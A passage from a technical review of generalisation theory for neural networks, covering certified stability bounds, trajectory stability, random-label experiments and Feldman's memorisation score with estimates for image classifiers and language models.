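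According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a stable estimate for a single example may need an extremely large number of runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers who retrain on subsets of the data often average over only about five runs. Testing on more examples does not fully solve the problem, because all test losses from one run share the same training noise.

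*LoRIF* (2026) reports one of the larger leave-one-out experiments. For each of 50 seeds, it trains GPT2-small once on the full data and 50 times with one example missing, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed share their starting weights and batches, except that the batch that loses an example has seven instead of eight. Even so, with the figures above and a correlation of 0.99, 50 pairs would give a standard error of 0.002, twice the size of the effect.

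*MAGIC* (2025) fixes the random seed and almost perfectly predicts the effect of randomly deleting training data by differentiating through the whole training run. This prediction is linear, so it can succeed only if the trained model's outputs respond smoothly to changes in the data. This fixed-seed response is the relevant one for a guarantee about a single run.

### Certified bounds for small networks

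Retraining tests only the replacements that someone tries. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) compute a bound that holds for every possible replacement. Their method builds on abstract gradient training and tracks an interval for each parameter instead of a single value. After every step, the intervals contain the parameters that training would have reached on any dataset with up to k replaced examples.

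1. The intervals start as single points, because all runs share the same initial weights.
2. At each step, interval arithmetic carries the ranges forward through the network and back through the gradient calculation. Gradient clipping limits what the unknown replacements can contribute.
3. The update then shifts and usually widens the parameter intervals.
4. After training, the method passes a test input through the network with these intervals as weights. The difference between the highest and lowest possible loss limits the effect of the replacements on that input.

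The intervals are always valid but can be much too wide. For example, suppose the loss is w²/2, η = 0.5, and w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The gradient equals w, so an exact step halves the interval to between −0.05 and 0.05. Plain interval arithmetic treats w and its gradient as unrelated and gives −0.15 to 0.15. The interval grows by a factor of 1.5 even though the step brings real runs closer together. This factor is 1 + ηβ, the growth factor in the worst-case argument for non-convex losses.

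The certificate also applies only to the observed dataset, which may be unusually stable, whereas the expected gap averages over all datasets. To account for the others, the authors borrow an idea from differential privacy. Let ε(S*) be the stability of a dataset S* that differs from S in d examples, and define

B(S) = max ε(S*) e^(−λd),

where the maximum is over all datasets S*. Replacing one example changes ln B by at most λ, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − p over the observed dataset S, the expected gap is at most

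B(S) · exp(λ√(n ln(1/p)/2) + nλ²/8).

At the default λ = 1/√n and p = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9. With 500 examples, the definition of B discounts a dataset with 22 replacements by only 63%, so the certificates must stay small even when dozens of examples are replaced at once. If they start at C/n and grow in proportion to the number of replacements, the final bound is about 0.066C. If the model were known to have uniform stability C/n, the bound would be 0.002C.

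The calculation is fast because intervals for a large k are also valid for any smaller k. For training runs of 100 steps on 500 examples, certificates for 100 values of k took between 2 and 3.5 seconds. The certified networks were small:

| Task | Certified network |
|---|---|
| Two interleaved crescents of points in a plane | 16 hidden units |
| Odd or even MNIST digits | one hidden layer of 4 to 32 units, on 50 features per image |
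| Animals or other objects, from ten ImageNet classes | one to five hidden layers, on fixed ResNet-18 features |
| Hate speech or other tweets | 16 hidden units, on fixed features from Gemma, Qwen or Llama |

The last three tasks used 500 training examples each. In the last one, training changed only the small classifier on top of the language model, so the certificate covers only that classifier.

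The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other bounds with guaranteed constants, such as the formula of Hardt and colleagues. They were comparable to versions of the older formulas that use estimated constants and so are not guaranteed to hold. On the crescents, an estimated version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound was consistently below the true gap.

The worst-case formula is easy to beat at these step sizes. With η = 0.05 and β = 1, the growth factor 1 + ηβ multiplies a separation by 17,000 over 200 steps and by about 10²¹ over 1,000. A bound can be many orders of magnitude smaller than that and still far exceed the generalisation gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that their bounds became looser with depth and tighter with stronger clipping. They point out that a smaller bound may only mean that the intervals are less exaggerated, not that the network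 generalises better.

Their main version also needs validation data to average the certified loss differences. With 1,000 validation examples and 100 values of k, sampling uncertainty adds about 0.019M, where M is the certified range of the loss, and the factor of 3.9 raises this to 0.075M. At the default λ, the bound cannot be smaller than 0.075M, even if replacing an example never changed the loss. If the same 1,000 examples were used as an ordinary test set, the network's population risk would be at most 0.039M above its measured value, with 95% probability.

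Another version needs no validation data but must cover every possible input. For the crescents, the plane was divided into 25 million cells, and the largest change in loss occurred far from any data. The paper also gives a bound on the generalisation gap of the observed run. For 500 examples and p = 0.05, this bound is 0.055M plus about 56 times the largest certified change in loss when all 500 examples may differ, so it is unlikely to be useful.

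### The stability of a whole trajectory

In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) bound the largest generalisation gap at any step of a training run, so the result does not depend on when training stops. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that earlier bounds of this type contain a measure of how strongly the trajectory depends on the data. That measure is intractable for practical optimisers, and Tuci and colleagues replace it with stability.

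Suppose a second run uses a dataset with J replaced examples. The trajectory has stability τ if, for any model selected from the first run, the second run passes through one whose loss differs by at most τJ on average over seeds, at every test point. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap over T steps is then at most

2√(2 ln T/J) + 2Jτ.

The first term is a class-wide bound for T models evaluated on J examples, and the second is the effect of replacing those J examples. Setting J = 1 gives an ordinary stability argument, and J = n gives a class-wide one. The best J lies between these and gives a bound of order τ^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. If τ is of order 1/n, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3).

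The general theorem for τ adds up L times the argument stability of every step. For a smooth convex loss with L = 1, η = 0.1, 500 steps and 50,000 examples, the sum is 0.5. The sum is unnecessary in this case because the bound on the distance in each run never decreases over time, so the final bound of 0.002 also covers all earlier steps.

For neural networks, Tuci and colleagues estimated τ by experiment. They trained a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, and GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, on MNIST images converted to graphs. After convergence, they fine-tuned each network for 500 steps on new data with the Adam optimiser. They then replaced 50 examples, repeated the fine-tuning and compared the two trajectories on 500 held-out examples, using five seeds. With batches of 64, they obtained these figures for the error rate:

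| Network | Step size | Estimated τ | Largest measured gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00047 | 10.2% | 104% |
| ViT | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00022 | 7.2% | 68% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00026 | 5.5% | 76% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00006 | 4.6% | 48% |

The bounds are 10 to 14 times the measured gaps, and the first, computed with J = 50, is vacuous. The same formula gives 68% at J = 240, so a better choice of J would make the bound informative, provided that J divides n. For GraphSAGE, the smaller step size reduced τ fourfold but the gap by only about a sixth.

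None of these figures is a guarantee, because τ is an estimate. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is optimistic, since nobody can check every possible test point. τ may be far too low. With the 0–1 loss, one changed prediction in one of the five seeds is enough to make the worst-case estimate 0.004 per replaced example. The reported values are much smaller, so they appear to be averages over the held-out examples rather than maxima. At τ = 0.004, the bound would be at least 139%.

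### Comparison with other bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which have produced informative guarantees for neural networks since 2017, apply to a random choice among similar networks. They depend on how much the distribution of trained networks differs from a reference distribution fixed beforehand. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an upper bound of 16.1% on the error rate of a randomised network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups and had a test error of 3.4%. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues reported a bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10. They compressed the network and used part of the training data to choose the reference distribution. Both bounds are on the error rate, so they are not directly comparable with bounds on the gap between training and test error. However, they hold with a stated probability and do not rely on an estimated stability constant.

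An ordinary test set gives a much tighter bound. With 10,000 test examples, the population error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% probability. Even with the 500 held-out examples that Tuci and colleagues used to estimate τ, the union bound for a finite class of models would limit this excess to 9.6 points at all 500 steps simultaneously.

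## Random labels and rare examples

The same network, trained the same way, can have a small generalisation gap on one dataset and a large one on another. Uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets, so it gives the same number for both and can't reflect the difference. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues raised this objection in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

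### Fitting labels drawn at random

They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, replaced every label with one of the ten classes at random, and trained several networks with unchanged optimiser settings. Nothing now connects the images with the labels, so no model can expect more than 10% accuracy on new data. The networks nevertheless fitted the training set almost perfectly:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
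|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

These runs used neither weight decay nor altered images. With weight decay, Inception still fitted the random labels but AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

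Randomly labelled images also come from a distribution, so the uniform stability constant must bound the expected generalisation gap on them too. For the small Inception network and the 0–1 loss, the constant is therefore at least about 0.90, over six times the gap of 0.14 on true labels. A gradually varying loss, such as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the label, doesn't make the constant much smaller, because this loss averages exactly 0.9 on new random labels and approaches zero on the training set as the probabilities assigned to the training labels approach 1.

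Suppose two neighbouring datasets differ only in the label of one photograph, which is "cat" in the first and "dog" in the second. A procedure that fits every training set will have a loss of 0 on the photograph with the label "cat" after training on the first dataset, and a loss of 1 after training on the second. Its uniform stability is therefore 1, even if all the other labels are correct. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that such a procedure may still be stable on average.

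*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't resolve the puzzle by supposing that SGD only ever reaches a small set of simple models. If it did, training on random labels would have led to a high training error.

### Bounds that depend on the data

On-average stability distinguishes the two cases, but only because it equals the expected generalisation gap. Explaining the difference would require bounding this stability by a quantity other than the gap, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged had proved difficult.

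Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018), in *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization*, tried to do this with the variance of the gradients across training examples. In the growth argument for non-convex losses, they replaced the largest gradient length L with

√(2βR(w_0) + ν²/2),

where ν² bounds that variance, averaged over datasets. They then trained a logistic regression, a three-layer ReLU network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. In all three, the measured variance near the end of training rose with the share of random labels.

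These experiments show that the variance follows the gap, but they do not test the bound, and the paper does not plot the bound's value. The theorem also requires step sizes of c/(t ln t) with c below 1/β. Over ten passes through 50,000 examples, these steps add up to 3.4c. With L = 1 and β = 100, the parameters would move by at most 0.034, which is probably too little to fit random labels.

Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound covers at most one pass over the training data, but networks need dozens of passes to fit random labels. The bound also depends on the final test loss, so it assumes part of the difference between true and random labels. The review *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) found no study of whether, when SGD makes many passes, the other data-dependent stability bounds shrink with n as the true error does. Outside stability theory, *Generalization Bounds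 for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) gives a bound for training with added noise, and this bound is lower for true labels than for corrupted ones.

### How much longer random labels take

Many stability bounds grow with the number of steps, so they are larger for random labels if those take longer to fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported that training time rose only by a small constant factor. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured it for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The number of passes needed for 95% training accuracy was close to

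a + b/n,

with a = 10.3 for true labels, a = 34.7 for random labels, and b about 75,000 for both. For 50,000 images, this gives about 12 passes and 36 passes, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio is 1.7 for 3,125 images and approaches 3.4 as n grows. Each setting had only one run, and the authors offer the formula as a summary of their data, not as a general law.

The bound for smooth convex losses is proportional to the number of passes, so it would be 3.1 times as large for random labels as for true labels. The non-convex bound with βc = 1 grows like √T, so it would be only 1.8 times as large. The Inception network's generalisation gap is 6.3 times as large for random labels.

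A bound proportional to the number of passes would also remain fairly large for true labels. At 95% training accuracy on random labels the gap is about 0.85, so a valid bound must be at least 0.85 after 36 passes, and therefore at least 0.28 after the 12 passes needed to fit true labels. This comparison assumes that each run stops once it fits its labels. If both runs instead last for a preset 40 passes, they have the same T and therefore the same bound.

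Lei and Ying's bounds use the loss during training instead of L. They may separate the cases further, because random labels keep the loss high for longer. However, the proofs cover only convex losses and very wide networks.

### When accuracy requires fitting rare examples

In the random-label experiment, fitting the training set does not improve predictions on new data. Feldman argued that on natural data, fitting the training set can be necessary for the best accuracy, even when it makes the model unstable.

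His model treats the data as a mixture of many types, each with a single label. One type might be birds of one species photographed from one angle. The learner has general information about how the types' frequencies are distributed, but not about the frequency of any particular type. In the hardest case, it also cannot predict a type's label without an example of that type.

Let φ be the frequency of a randomly chosen type. A type with frequency φ appears exactly once among n examples with probability nφ(1 − φ)^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once is

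τ = E[φ²(1 − φ)^(n−1)] / E[φ(1 − φ)^(n−1)].

Every such example that a model gets wrong therefore adds τ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner. This added error is significant if a large share of the data comes from types with frequencies near 1/n.

In a numerical example based on one of Feldman's, there are 50,000 training examples and two equally likely labels. Half of all data comes from 25,000 atypical types, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half comes from 1.25 billion outlier types, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. About 9,200 atypical types and 25,000 outlier types then appear exactly once in the training set, and the learner can't tell which are which. Learning an outlier's label does almost nothing for accuracy on new data, but learning the labels of the 9,200 atypical types affects accuracy on 18% of it.

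| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Guesses on types seen once | 34% | 43% | 0.09 |

The second learner has a much smaller gap but a worse test error. A bound that doesn't use the frequencies of the types cannot show that the test error is worse, because the bound must also hold when every type seen once is an outlier. In that case, fitting such an example lowers the training error by as much as it raises the gap, so it does not reduce the sum of training error and bound.

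A less artificial case is Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/n. For two classes, guessing on these examples raises the error 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%. If no types have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring such examples raises the error very little.

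A model still needs to fit rare examples when labels are noisy. If there are two possible labels and each is wrong 10% of the time, the observed label is still the better guess for a type of example seen once, and ignoring it adds only a fifth less error than it would with clean labels.

For images, where no exact input ever recurs, the argument also assumes that fitting an example changes the predictions for other members of its type. Otherwise, one could change a model's predictions at the training points alone, with no effect on test error. Feldman proved that the assumption holds for nearest-neighbour rules on well-separated types and for some linear classifiers in high dimensions. For deep networks, he argues only that it is likely.

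### The memorisation score

To connect fitting with stability, Feldman defined the memorisation score of a training example (x_i, y_i) as

P[A(S) predicts y_i at x_i] − P[A(S without example i) predicts y_i at x_i],

where the probabilities cover the algorithm's random choices. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it trains on it.

Averaging the first term over the training set gives the training accuracy, and averaging the second gives the leave-one-out accuracy, which in expectation is the test accuracy of a model trained on n − 1 examples. A model with 100% training accuracy and 80% leave-one-out accuracy therefore has an average score of 0.2. All its examples may score 0.2, or a fifth of them may score 1 and the rest 0. Uniform stability is sensitive to the highest score, while on-average stability is sensitive to the mean.

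With random labels, replacing one training example changes the average loss almost only on that example. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training images, but their predictions for a new image were spread evenly across the classes. Averaged over starting weights, the loss on an unrelated image is therefore close to 0.9 whichever labels the training set contains.

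### Estimates for image classifiers

For 50,000 examples, estimating every score to a standard error of 0.1 by leaving out one example at a time would take about five million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not, so every network contributed to every score. With 4,000 networks, the standard error is at most about 0.017. The scores apply to training sets 70% as large as the original.

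On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. High-scoring images therefore helped somewhat more than average ones, although some were mislabelled or unrecognisable.

The theory also predicts that individual memorised images should help with similar test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which training on one image with a score of at least 0.25 raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs on CIFAR-100, covering 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888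 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all the overall loss.

This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised images appear in such pairs. The others may have weaker effects or none, as the theory allows for outliers. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, which reflect how the dataset was collected. However, over 80% of the pairs had weaker effects.

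When Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a network trained on all the data and retrained only the final classifier, just 38 images scored above 0.25, so this method alone would have missed almost all of the effect.

Larger networks do not necessarily memorise more by this measure. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100, using 400 random subsets for each size. The average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. At 20 layers, training accuracy was already close to 100%, but accuracy on left-out images kept improving in deeper networks. On ImageNet, where training accuracy stayed below 100%, the average score rose with size. In larger networks, the scores were also more concentrated near 0 and 1, and some ambiguous or mislabelled images had higher scores.

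Lukasik and colleagues also found that training a small network on the outputs of a larger one reduced memorisation and improved test accuracy. Memorisation scores dropped mostly for images whose scores rise with network size, so some of the memorisation in ordinary training appears unnecessary.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score really measures generalisation, because it depends on whether a model can classify an example it hasn't seen. For a network that fits every training example, the score is indeed 1 minus the accuracy on the left-out example. But this is an objection to the score's name and doesn't affect its use as a measure of stability.

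### Estimates for language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the score to text by measuring how often a model correctly predicts the next token (a word or part of one). For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of two million documents.

| Collection | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Approximate average score |
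|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 44.21% | 27.90% | 0.16 |
| RealNews | 47.59% | 31.09% | 0.17 |
| Wikipedia | 66.35% | 49.55% | 0.17 |

Unusual documents, such as tables, multilingual pages and text in capitals, had the highest scores, with one news item reaching 0.65. Repetitive texts with many near-copies scored about 0.04, because removing one copy leaves the others. The hardest documents also scored low, because models failed to learn them even when trained on them. These models made 60 passes over the data and began to overfit after about five, so the averages probably overstate memorisation in models trained for fewer passes.

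Training a larger model hundreds of times is too expensive. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) instead used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to estimate the effect of training on a text in the Pythia language models. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in one with 12 billion.

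Studies with fewer runs give less precise estimates. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) fine-tuned language models to score answers, and left each human preference judgement out of only five training runs. For a right-or-wrong outcome, five runs give a standard error of up to 0.22. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on complementary halves of the data are enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate.

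### The conflict with uniform stability

If a procedure has uniform stability ε for the 0–1 loss, training on an example can raise the probability of predicting it correctly by at most ε. In the example with atypical types and outliers, a type seen once would otherwise have an even chance of a correct prediction. The procedure's error must therefore exceed the best possible by at least

0.184(½ − ε).

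For ε = 0.1, this is 7.4 percentage points. Feldman proved a general version, so no learner can have both small uniform stability and the best accuracy on data with many such types.

Results on differentially private training, which enforces a strong form of stability, agree with this. Feldman cites private models with 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The noise added for privacy may also reduce accuracy on common examples, so rare types may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

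Arpit and colleagues found that some regularisers make networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on test accuracy. Feldman points out that almost all those networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must have memorised many of those labels. The finding therefore does not show that memorisation is unnecessary.

On-average stability can still be small when rare types make up little of the data. Suppose 98% of the data comes from common types that the learner predicts perfectly, and the rest comes from 1,000 rare types with a frequency of 1/50,000 each. With 50,000 training examples and two labels, about 368 of the rare types appear once and another 368 never appear. A learner that fits every training example has the best possible error, 0.37%, and a generalisation gap of the same size, even though its uniform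 stability is 1.

For deep networks trained over many passes, a proof of on-average stability would need to use properties of the data that keep the average small. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether data-dependent lower bounds could show that existing analyses of on-average stability are tight.
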